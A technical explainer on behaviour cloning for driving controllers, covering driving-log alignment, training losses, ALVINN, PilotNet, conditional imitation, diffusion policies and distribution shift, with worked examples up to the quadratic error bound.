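# Training driving controllers from human driving data: behaviour cloning, distribution shift and evolutionary tuning

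## What a driving controller does and what a recorded drive contains

A driving controller is a function that takes a car's sensor readings and outputs steering and acceleration. Engineers can write one by hand, or they can record people driving and train a neural network to do roughly what the person did when given the same sensor readings. The second approach is called behaviour cloning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to ALVINN, a system of the late 1980s that turned road images into steering commands, and to NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steered a car on real roads in 2016 after training on human driving.

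A controller fitted this way often drives worse than expected. Its small errors move the car into situations that the recordings do not contain, a problem called distribution shift. Much of the later research is on measuring or fixing this problem.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Machine-learning papers usually call the controller a "policy". Roboticists use "input", "control" and "action" interchangeably (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

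### One row of a driving log

A recorded drive is a long table. Each row holds what the sensors reported at one moment and what the driver was doing with the car. Here is a single row, with invented numbers:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | 412.35 s | Recorder's clock |
| Camera frame | No. 8,247 | Windscreen camera |
| Distance to vehicle ahead | 31.2 m | Radar |
| Speed | 13.4 m/s | Car's internal data network |
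| Steering-wheel angle | −4.5° (slightly right) | Car's internal data network |
| Acceleration | 0.3 m/s² | Motion sensor |

The car is travelling at about 48 km/h, turning slightly to the right and accelerating gently. Some logs contain pedal positions as well as acceleration. The two are not interchangeable, because the same pedal position produces less acceleration uphill.

In real logs, sensors record at different rates. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 204.9 hours of everyday driving from 173 people. Its cameras take 20 pictures a second, while speed, steering and pedal readings arrive 100 times a second, radar readings 20 times and satellite positions 10 to 20 times. There are about five steering readings for every picture, and the time stamps show which one belongs with it. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes how the company aligns recordings from a fleet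 of 60 driving-school cars in Germany. It uses one front camera as the reference clock, pairs the other cameras' images with it if they fall within 20 milliseconds, interpolates the speed readings, and thins the result to 10 rows a second. Alignment matters because a car at 48 km/h travels more than a metre in a tenth of a second.

A drive recorded at 20 rows a second produces 72,000 rows an hour, and most of them show uneventful driving. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small controller in the CARLA driving simulator on about 3.3 hours of demonstrations, cut into 236,882 overlapping quarter-second windows. The car was going straight in 89% of them and braking in 2%, even though Kieto had set quotas for left turns, right turns and straight crossings. A 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of driving up to the junction and away from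 it.

Not every row in a driving log records a person driving. The cars in BATON have driver-assistance systems, which were on for 49% of the hours the cars were moving. Extracting only human actions from such a log requires checking the field that records whether assistance was active and dropping the rows where it was.

### State, observation, action and expert

The *state* is the true situation of the car and road. Gammelli and colleagues define it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines everything the system will do next. How much to include depends on the purpose. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city streets, but the tyres, engine and suspension also matter for a racing car. In traffic, the state also includes other road users, even a cyclist hidden behind a parked van.

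The *observation* is what the sensors measure, and it nearly always contains less information than the state. A single camera frame does not show whether the car in front is braking or pulling away. A common remedy is to give the controller the last few observations together, as Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Kieto's controller receives five frames at a time, covering a quarter of a second.

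The *action* is what the controller outputs in response, and the *expert* is whoever supplies the actions that count as correct. Yaak uses driving instructors with more than 10,000 hours of teaching experience as its experts, treats their driving as optimal, and keeps the learners' driving separate. In simulation, the expert is often a program. Kieto mostly used CARLA's built-in autopilot, which reads the true state directly from the simulator. The expert's driving is therefore the standard used in training, but it isn't necessarily the best possible driving. Guan and colleagues note that a path in a human driving log is what one driver did on one occasion, and that another path may have been just as good.

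### How training adjusts a neural network

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve:

output = φ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's and b are the adjustable numbers, and φ is the curve, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next, and the last layer's outputs are the action. Without the curve, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. Kieto's network has 1,358,211 adjustable numbers. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network adapted from the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, with about 380 million adjustable numbers, and retrains roughly 5% of them.

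Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network currently is. That number is the *loss*. When the goal is to copy an expert, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it in this general form:

loss(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, oᵢ for the observation in row i, yᵢ for what the expert did there, and π_θ(oᵢ) for the network's output. L measures the gap between yᵢ and π_θ(oᵢ), and the loss is the average gap over N rows.

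*Gradient descent* is the usual way to reduce the loss. Take a toy controller with one weight, which steers by w times the car's distance to the left of the lane centre. In one recorded row the car is 0.5 m to the left and the driver steered −4°. With w = −6 the controller gives −3°, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (−3 + 4) × 0.5 = 1, so lowering w slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates the slope and moves w a little way against it. With a step size of 0.5, the first step changes w to −6.5 and the output to −3.25°, and the squared error falls to about 0.56. In a real network the chain rule gives the slopes for all the weights at once, and each step uses a small batch of rows instead of the whole log. Kieto's full training run took 21,750 such steps on batches of 409 windows, in under two hours.

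### Three levels of output

A network can intervene in driving at the level of the pedals, the path or the route.

At the lowest level, a driving controller outputs *pedal and steering commands*. Kieto's controller produces three numbers 20 times a second: throttle and brake between 0 and 1, and steering between −1 and 1. This approach is appealing because it needs hardly any engineering between the network and the car. However, according to Guan and colleagues, such outputs are hard to interpret and constrain. For example, a steering value of 0.1 is not enough to tell whether the car will clear the kerb.

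One level up, the network outputs a *short planned path*. Every tenth of a second, the Lao Siji controller plans eight future positions and headings, covering the next four seconds. Software can check this plan against the road edge and nearby vehicles before the car follows it. A second component, the *low-level controller*, then has to track the path. It is usually a feedback rule that measures the gap between the car's actual and planned positions and converts it into steering and pedal commands. It often runs faster than the planner. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its motion about 10 times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second.

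The extra component can cause problems of its own. When Gao and colleagues passed Lao Siji's raw plans directly to the simulator's tracking controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. The tracker penalised position errors but not steering, so when a plan demanded harder braking than the brakes could deliver, it steered to try to compensate. Gao and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer of hand-written rules that sets the speed along the path. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) notes a related problem, which is that the tracker's commands become unstable when plans change from one moment to the next.

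Guan and colleagues report that planned paths have become the dominant output in research. This is partly because a path is easier to score against a recording than a pedal position is. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) holds that neither output is better in every case, which seems the safer conclusion.

The top-level decision is the *route choice*, which is whether to go left, right or straight on at the next junction. Most learned controllers receive the route as an input and do not choose it. They need it because the same view of a junction can call for three different actions depending on where the car is going, so recordings without the route pair similar views with conflicting actions. The original openpilot model had no route input and could not turn at intersections. Gao and colleagues added one, made up of up to 40 points along the intended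 road, reaching 72 metres ahead. In Kieto's system, the points follow the first available branch at each junction, so just before a turn they sometimes disagree with the direction the expert is about to take.

### Letting the controller drive

When a controller drives a real or simulated car, each action changes the next sensor readings. A single run with the controller driving is called a *rollout*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, written T or H. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200.

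In an *open-loop test*, the tester feeds the controller recorded observations and compares its outputs with what the human did. There is no rollout, so even if the controller outputs a hard left that would put the car in a ditch, the next image still shows the road the human stayed on. In a *closed-loop test*, the controller drives, and the score depends on where the car ends up. Open-loop tests are easy to run and exactly repeatable, but they cannot measure whether a controller recovers from its own mistakes.

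*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts NAVSIM, which scores a four-second plan made from one logged frame, with simulators that rebuild real streets from driving data and let the controller drive through them for 20 to 100 seconds. The second version of NAVSIM falls between these, because it adds a further plan made from views near the place the human driver reached four seconds later. Guan and colleagues put NAVSIM in a separate class, "non-reactive" simulation. Some closed-loop tests are also not fully interactive. In the AlpaSim simulator, as the Lao Siji team used it, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the controlled car does.

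### Matching actions or scoring the driving

There are two ways to improve a controller. One is to make it match recorded actions more closely. The other is to let it drive, score the result, and change it to raise the score.

Matching a recording has the advantage that every row contains a target. The loss measures how far each output missed and in which direction, and gradient descent can use that directly. But closeness to a recording is a narrow standard. Yang and colleagues describe two paths equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking and acceleration, which a loss based only on distance would score the same.

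A well-designed score can reward what people want from a drive. In the AlpaSim test of Lao Siji, a drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres or more to the side of its route. Otherwise the score rose with progress, reaching the maximum once the car had covered 80% of the distance in the original recording. The score didn't measure comfort, so it wouldn't penalise Yang and colleagues' jerky path either.

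Scores are also harder to learn from. A single score for a drive of 1,200 decisions does not show which decisions produced it, and there is often no differentiable formula linking the weights to the score, which gradient descent would need. Reinforcement learning estimates which actions raised the score. Evolutionary methods, such as genetic algorithms, try many candidate controllers and build on those that score best. Both need a large number of rollouts, and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as a main reason why imitation of recorded drives is still the dominant form of training. Many projects train a controller by imitation first, then refine it with scores or other feedback.

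Human recordings are also a convenient starting point because people drive anyway, so the data accumulate without an untested controller having to drive. Nobody has to write rules for every situation or a scoring formula. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, add that imitation uses data efficiently early in training. They also call demonstrations costly to collect and often noisy, whereas Guan and colleagues call human driving logs abundant. Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to different kinds of driving. Ordinary driving is easy to collect. BATON grew from 129 to 204.9 hours in three months, largely because drivers who already had recording devices in their cars agreed to share their recordings. Rare and dangerous moments are costly to collect because they occur in ordinary traffic only by chance.

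## How behaviour cloning turns recorded drives into a controller

Behaviour cloning turns a driving log into a set of network weights. Engineers match sensor readings to the driver's actions, thin out repetitive stretches, choose the network's inputs and outputs, train it, and select which version to put in the car.

### Preparing the recordings

The separate recordings from each drive must first be aligned in time. In its early drives, NVIDIA's PilotNet team logged steering with a phone and filmed the road with separate cameras. The team synchronised them by filming the phone's clock at the start of each drive (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*). Matching can be stricter in simulation. Kieto paired a camera image with a laser scan only if they came from the same or neighbouring simulator steps, and dropped the frame otherwise.

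The recorded actions may need processing too. A keyboard key is either up or down, so Kieto smoothed key presses into gradual steering and throttle before storing them. Some datasets contain no steering or pedal readings, only the positions a vehicle passed through. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes a way to infer the movement between each pair of successive positions. Replaying those movements in a simulator reproduced the original paths with an average error of 0.001 m.

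A few wrong labels can make a controller much worse. PilotNet's planned path used to jiggle from one frame to the next, and Bojarski and colleagues traced this to mislabelled recordings. They now run a trained network over newly labelled data and send their most experienced labellers the segments where the network and the labels disagree most.

When most rows show straight road, a network can reach a low average loss while handling turns badly. One remedy is to select which rows to train on. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, took 10 frames a second because closer frames are nearly identical, and included extra frames from curves. Another remedy is to balance each training batch. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017)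 used equal numbers of examples for each turn command in every batch. Quotas on whole recordings are less effective. Kieto's data was 89% straight driving despite such quotas.

### The cloning objective

Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, the loss needs a definite form. The usual choice is squared error. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it for a miniature car that receives a camera image and a turn command and outputs steering s and speed v:

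loss(θ) = (1/N) Σ [ w_s (sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² + w_v (vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)² ]

The hats mark the network's outputs. The weight on steering is 1 and the weight on speed is at most 0.25, because keeping to the route depends mainly on steering. These weights are a judgement about what matters in driving and do not come from the data.

The alternative is log-likelihood. Here the network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the loss is low when that distribution gave high probability to what the expert did:

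loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

If the distribution is a bell curve with centre μ and a fixed width σ, then −log π_θ(a | o) equals (a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising the squared error is equivalent to minimising the negative log-likelihood. Using squared error therefore amounts to assuming that experts' actions scatter around a single correct value.

Training passes over the data many times, and each pass, called an *epoch*, produces a slightly different controller. Engineers commonly keep the one with the lowest loss on recordings held out of training. The PilotNet team also tested the network after every epoch in a simulator built from recorded video.

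### ALVINN

ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the original 1988 version, which learned from 1,200 artificial road images labelled with the correct steering and drove the van at half a metre a second along a 400-metre woodland path. The images took about six hours of computation to generate, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads made errors on sharp real bends. By 1991 the system was learning from a person at the wheel instead, as Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains.

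The later network had only 4,950 connections. It reduced each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 inputs. Each input fed all 5 hidden units, and each hidden unit fed all 30 outputs.

Each output stood for one steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was a bell-shaped hill of activity centred on the direction the driver had chosen:

xᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/10)

Here xᵢ is the target for output i, and dᵢ is its distance from the correct direction, counted in outputs. Suppose the driver's direction falls halfway between outputs 17 and 18. Both then have a target of 0.98, and the targets for successive outputs on either side fall to 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13.

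To steer, the software found the most active output and took the centre of mass of the hill around it. Using just the four middle outputs of the example:

(16 × 0.80 + 17 × 0.98 + 18 × 0.98 + 19 × 0.80) / 3.56 = 17.5

The centre of mass allowed finer steering than picking the most active output, which could only have given 17 or 18. The hill also made learning easier, because a slightly different image needed only slightly different targets. If the target were one output on and the rest off, a small shift of the road in the image could require switching that output off and its neighbour on.

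The network trained while a person drove at about 6 km/h. Pomerleau saw that a long straight would make the network forget how to take bends, so he kept a store of 200 examples. Each new camera image produced 15 examples, most of them shifted copies that showed the van off-centre. These 15 replaced the ten stored examples with the lowest error and five more chosen at random. Removing the low-error examples kept straight road from filling the store. The random removals cleared out examples recorded when the driver briefly steered wrongly, which the network could never fit and which would otherwise have piled up.

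After each replacement the network trained once on all 200 examples. About 50 rounds were enough, which took five minutes and covered roughly half a kilometre of road. ALVINN could then process 25 images a second and drive at the van's top speed of about 32 km/h. It drove up to 800 metres at a time, stopping at the end of the road or at a difficult junction. Pomerleau trained a separate network for each type of road.

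### PilotNet

PilotNet applied the same idea with far more data and computing power. By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey. The network had a fixed layer that normalised the image, five *convolutional* layers and three ordinary ones. A convolutional layer slides one small set of adjustable weights across the whole image, so a lane edge triggers the same response wherever it appears. Because the weights are reused, the network had about 27 million connections but only 250,000 weights.

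Bojarski and colleagues' network had a single output, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A left bend of radius 50 m gives −0.02 and a straight road gives 0, whereas r would be infinite on a straight road. Using the radius also made the output independent of any one car's steering geometry. They trained the network with squared error and added views from side cameras so that the car could learn to return to its lane. Adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

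The car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It drove 10 miles of a New Jersey motorway without an intervention. The network's early layers responded to the outline of the road, although steering was the only training signal.

The controller still depended heavily on its recordings. For a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team tuned it with drives recorded on the course in wet weather. Performance dropped when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lanes after the fencing and banners around the course changed. Retraining on new recordings fixed both problems.

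### Adding a turn command

PilotNet followed lanes but could not take a requested turn. Codevilla and colleagues added a command cᵢ to every training example:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

F is the controller, and ℓ is the squared error on steering plus a weighted squared error on acceleration. During recording, the driver pressed a button to mark the next command: follow the road, turn left, go straight or turn right. When the controller is in use, a navigation system or a passenger supplies the command.

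Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the command into the network. One treats the command as an extra input alongside the image and the speed, but the network can learn to ignore it. The other, called branching, gives each command its own final layers and uses the command to select which of them to use. They trained both versions on two hours of human driving in one CARLA town, then tested them on 50 trips there and 50 in a town not in the training data.

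| Controller | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% |

The arrow barely helped, because the car eventually left the road to take a shortcut. On a one-fifth-scale truck, the switch missed no turns on a route with 14 junctions, while the extra-input version missed 11%. The controller with no command seemed better in one respect, driving 5.76 km between infractions in the training town, against 2.34 km for the switch. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to take the easiest road at each junction.

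### Why squared error fails when drivers disagree

A turn command settles only the disagreements that someone has labelled. Consider an obstacle in the middle of a wide lane. Half the drivers steer +0.2 radians to pass on one side and half steer −0.2 to pass on the other. If the controller outputs a, its average squared error is:

½(a − 0.2)² + ½(a + 0.2)² = a² + 0.04

The loss is lowest at a = 0, where it is 0.04, but this output drives the car straight into the obstacle. Passing safely on either side has a loss of 0.08. More data doesn't help, because every recording is already correct. If 70% of drivers choose the positive side, the minimum moves to 0.08 radians, which may still not be enough to clear the obstacle. Using absolute error doesn't help either, because with an even split every output from −0.2 to 0.2 has the same loss.

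In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a controller trained to minimise squared error on four simple maps, each with between 2 and 16 valid routes. It took the average of the routes, which was invalid, and failed every time. The test was harsh because the controller had to commit to 60 steps from a single image. A car that takes a new reading 20 times a second has more chances to leave the average route, because if it drifts slightly left, it may reach a position from which nearly all the recorded drivers went left.

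### Outputs that allow several answers

One solution is to divide steering into bins and predict a probability for each. In the obstacle example, the bins at −0.2 and +0.2 each receive about one half, and the bin at 0 receives almost nothing. The controller then picks a likely bin. ALVINN's 30 outputs worked in a similar way. Pomerleau found that at a fork the network could produce peaks in two widely separated directions. Choosing one peak avoided steering toward their average, but the choice could switch between frames, making the steering oscillate. Bins also reduce precision. If steering and acceleration have separate bins, the controller can combine a left turn with the braking that belonged to a right turn.

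A *mixture* output keeps the actions continuous. The network predicts several bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a share of the probability, and training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. For the obstacle, the best single curve, with centre 0 and width 0.2, gives each recorded action a log-likelihood of 0.19. Two curves centred on ±0.2 with widths of 0.02 give 2.30, so training favours them. The controller must choose one curve, because the average of the mixture is still 0.

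*Diffusion* generates an action by gradually removing noise. During training, the program mixes an expert action a₀ with random noise ε:

aₜ = √ᾱₜ · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ shrinks and noise makes up more of the mixture. The network receives aₜ, t and the observation, and learns to predict ε. To drive, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The loss is again squared error, but averaging does less harm here. Once a partly denoised action is closer to +0.2 than to the alternatives, removing the best estimate of the remaining noise moves it further towards +0.2. Different starting noise can therefore produce different valid actions.

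A controller that turns random noise into actions can still favour one of several equally good options. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports a robot task in which pushing an object clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well and both directions were equally common in every training batch. In all ten training runs, the controller could end up using one direction almost exclusively. That matters little if the only aim is to get past an obstacle. More seriously, a smooth function from noise to actions must also produce actions between the valid ones, so some starting noise leads to a bad action. On the two hardest maps of Datres and colleagues, with 16 routes each, controllers of this general kind found nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

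### Diffusion-2BC

Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, tried to make diffusion more reliable by adding back some ordinary regression. A shared set of layers processes the image and feeds two branches. One predicts noise, as above. The other predicts the expert's action directly, with squared error. Training minimises a weighted sum:

loss = α · (squared error on the action) + (1 − α) · (squared error on the noise)

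Machado and Antonelo either fixed α at 0.3 or let it decay from 1 towards 0.01. They used the direct branch to help the shared layers learn useful features, then discarded it after training, so its averaged actions never reached the car.

They compared three controllers. In a test called Claw, each controller had to pick a point on any of several objects in an image. In CARLA, the controllers received a map-like overhead view, with or without the intended route drawn on it, and learned from a hand-written program that followed set routes.

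| Test | Regression | Diffusion | Diffusion-2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw, mean distance from a valid point (lower is better) | 4.02 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| CARLA with route, mean distance | 1,430 m | 1,340 m | 1,498 m |
| CARLA with route, share of time limit completed | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| CARLA without route, training town, mean distance in simulator units | 125 | 52 | 305 |
| CARLA without route, new town, mean distance in simulator units | 71 | 166 | 384 |

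With the route visible, Diffusion-2BC drove every test without an infraction by epoch 150, while plain diffusion took until epoch 300. Without the route, plain diffusion did worse than regression in the training town, so being able to represent several actions was not enough by itself to beat regression.

The results without a route are promising, but they come from only two training runs per method in the training town and one in the new town, with five drives from a single starting point. Each figure is also the best among several saved versions. Machado and Antonelo switched off the checks for red lights and stop signs, and left traffic for future work. The slowness of the diffusion methods is another obstacle. On a desktop graphics card, either one took 32 seconds to make 100 decisions, or about three a second, while regression took 5 seconds.

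It is also unclear how much of diffusion's advantage comes from handling disagreement. In an earlier experiment by Machado and Antonelo, on a racing game with no junctions, diffusion scored 861 on average and regression 639. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with other methods on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for all of them. Regression matched the other methods on most tasks. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples barely changed the success rate, which would be surprising if the samples conflicted. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gains to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. Datres and colleagues likewise found little disagreement in standard robot datasets, and regression was competitive on them.

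Those benchmarks mostly involve robot arms. For driving, *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that allowing several actions made the car drive better and behave more consistently. A reasonable approach is to start with regression and a route input, then look for situations where the recordings still conflict.

### Commands, changes in commands and planned paths

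The earliest PilotNet output a steering command. Bojarski and colleagues explain that later versions dropped this because the same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. The 2020 version output a path of 100 points spaced a metre apart. Training on the paths people had driven had led to poor driving on the road, so this version learned from lane centres marked by human labellers, which is not strictly behaviour cloning.

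Another option is to output the *change* in each command. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) does this for a simulated racing car:

aₜ = clip(aₜ₋₁ + Δaₜ, a_min, a_max)

The clip keeps the command within the limits of the pedals and steering wheel. The controller needs the current command as an input because its output is a change to that command. That controller learned mainly from scores, but the output format works for cloning too. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) uses a 7 by 13 grid of accelerations and steering rates, rescaled at every step to what is comfortable at that moment. In one version, the middle choice repeats the last action. The drawback is that the same choice stands for different physical commands at different moments.

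Errors also accumulate when the controller outputs changes to the steering command. An error of 0.001 radians in each change, repeated 20 times a second, grows to 0.02 radians in one second unless the controller corrects it, while a constant error of 0.001 radians in the command itself stays the same size. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes this trade-off for robot arms, where changes are easier to learn but noise and delays can accumulate into drift.

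The format of the planned path makes a large difference. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) tested nine combinations of path format and method for generating the points. The best combination used points along the route for steering and a separate set of timed positions for speed, and it did better than a single path encoding both.

The formats can also be converted into one another. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) converted recorded positions into accelerations and curvatures for training, and converted the network's outputs back into positions. This was more accurate on average over longer predictions than predicting positions directly. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) passes pedal and steering outputs through a differentiable model of the car, so that gradient descent can reduce the difference between the resulting path and the recorded one. It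 reports better closed-loop driving than training on the commands alone. Direct commands remain competitive. The diffusion controller in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which outputs throttle, steering and brake, beat the previous best result on the Bench2Drive closed-loop test.

### A cloning study in CARLA

Kieto's 2026 study takes a small controller through the whole procedure and labels how strong the evidence is for each claim. To control the mix of turns, a program found the possible manoeuvres at each starting point, let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds, and kept the recording only if the car had made a manoeuvre that was still needed. Kieto then trained the controller on the first 70% of each recording's examples in each direction and validated it on the rest.

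The measured results are all open-loop. The released version, from epoch 10, had an average steering error of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. A controller that never steered would have an error of about 0.030, because the average steering command in the training data was only that far from centre. The average brake error was 0.017. Never braking would give an error of at most 0.020, because the brake was on in just 2% of examples. The controller scored 0.78 on a measure of turn detection that runs from 0 to 1. Its squared error was nearly twice as high in right turns as on straight road. Training to epoch 50 and beyond roughly halved the loss again but raised turn detection only to 0.82.

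The claims about driving are Kieto's own observations, and Kieto kept no counts of routes completed or infractions. Kieto reports that the controller drove for hours without a collision, on both familiar and new routes, and could also drive in a town absent from its training data. It sometimes left the road and returned, even though the training data contained no deliberate recovery examples. Kieto proposed testing recovery from set starting offsets but did not run the test. An early version, trained on about seven minutes of driving, reportedly crashed in one run out of ten, but the release contains no data from it.

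Even if the report is accurate, hours without a collision mean less than they would on a real road, because the simulation had no other cars or pedestrians. The controller also received the locations of points along the lane, which the simulator calculated from its map and the car's exact position. During data collection, these points were also drawn on the road in the camera images. The controller may therefore have succeeded in a new town as much by following the points as by recognising an unfamiliar road, and Kieto did not test it without them.

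## Distribution shift and how small errors grow

A cloned controller, or clone, learns from the situations its expert got into, but when it drives, its own actions determine the situations it faces. Every clone makes small errors, and how serious they become depends largely on what it does next.

### Two sets of states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the problem with two averages. Let d_E stand for the mix of states that comes up when the expert drives for T steps, and d_π for the mix that comes up when controller π drives for T steps. Then:

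training loss = average of ℓ(s, π) over states s from d_E

loss while driving = average of ℓ(s, π) over states s from d_π

Here ℓ(s, π) is the difference between the controller's action and the expert's in state s. Behaviour cloning minimises the first average. How well the controller drives depends on d_π, because the total cost of a drive is T times the average cost per step over states drawn from d_π. *Distribution shift* is the difference between d_E and d_π.

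Minimising the second average directly is hard because any change to the controller's weights also changes d_π, and there is usually no formula for that effect. The only way to find out which states a controller reaches is to let it drive.

Overfitting is a different problem. An overfitted controller has learned accidental details of its training rows, so it does badly on new rows even if a human recorded them on the same roads. A change of town or weather also makes the sensor readings unfamiliar, but the controller did not cause it. A human driving through the new town would record equally unfamiliar readings. PilotNet's trouble when the sun came out in Las Vegas was of this kind. Engineers can tell the three problems apart by measuring the loss on different sets of states:

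| Problem | Loss is low on | Loss is high on |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training rows | New human driving on the same roads |
| Change of surroundings | New human driving on the same roads | Human driving in the new town or weather |
| Shift caused by the controller | New human driving on the same roads | States the controller reaches on the same roads |

The last measurement takes more work, because someone has to supply the expert's action in states the expert never reached.

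*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear regression that learned to predict a person's steering in a driving video game from simplified screen images. When it drove the car itself, it failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. Overfitting was not the cause, because its error on held-out images was close to its training error. A linear controller was also not too simple for the track, because one trained on states that earlier versions had reached soon drove with almost no failures.

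Bagnell's explanation is that the errors cascade. When the controller steers slightly differently from the person, the car moves off the centre of the road and the images stop looking like the training images. The controller is then more likely to make another error, which takes the car closer to the edge of the road, where the controller has even fewer training examples. Recording every possible image isn't a realistic solution, because there are too many and there may be no controller of the chosen type that can handle them all.

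### A lane-keeping example

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s whose controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Let e be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and h its heading error in radians, which is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. The car covers 2 m between decisions, so for small angles:

new e = e + 2h

new h = h + u

Here u is the steering output, expressed as the change in heading over one step. The model leaves out delays, tyre slip and bends.

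Suppose the expert follows the rule u = −0.02e − 0.3h, which steers the car back towards the centre and straightens it as it gets there, but drives so well that e and h are zero in every recorded row. Then u is also zero in every row, and the recordings contain no information about how the expert corrects an offset. Any rule of the form u = −ae − bh fits them perfectly, whatever the values of a and b, even if a is negative and the car steers away from the centre.

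Now give three clones the same small fault, a constant steering error of 0.05 degrees (0.00087 radians) per step. All three have exactly the same loss on the recordings, but they drive very differently:

| Clone's steering output | Offset after 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| error (no correction) | 0.08 m | 0.76 m | 2.1 m |
| error − 0.02e − 0.3h | 0.03 m | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
| error + 0.02e | 0.09 m | 5.1 m | Far off the road |

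In the first clone, the heading error grows steadily, and each step's heading error adds to the offset. After n steps the offset is 0.00087 × n(n − 1) metres, so it grows roughly with the square of time. An offset of 2.1 m puts most cars well over the lane marking.

The second clone settles about 0.04 m from the centre, where its correction, 0.02 × 0.044, cancels the error. The third steers away from the centre more strongly the further off it gets, so its offset soon grows by about 20% a step.

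A constant error is a pessimistic assumption. If the first clone's errors had the same typical size but were random and independent from step to step, its typical offset after five seconds would be about 0.35 m instead of 2.1 m, though the offset would still grow over time.

Real drivers also wander a little, so their recordings contain some information about corrections, but the corrections can be very small. With the car 5 cm off centre, the expert in this example corrects by 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees, which is hardly more than the clone's own error. At half a metre off centre, the correction would be ten times as large and much easier to learn, but a careful driver rarely gets that far off.

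### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived an upper limit on the damage a given error rate can do. They treated each action as either right or wrong and gave each step of a drive a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the clone's error rates at each step in the expert's states, and let ε be their average over the T steps of a drive.

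Until the clone makes its first mistake, it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in one of the expert's states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that there is no guarantee about what it will do. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them. Adding up over all the steps gives:

extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

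A drive of 100 seconds at ten decisions a second has T = 1,000. With ε = 0.0001, the clone would make 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 mistakes per drive on average if mistakes had no effect on later states. With compounding, the average is at most 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100.

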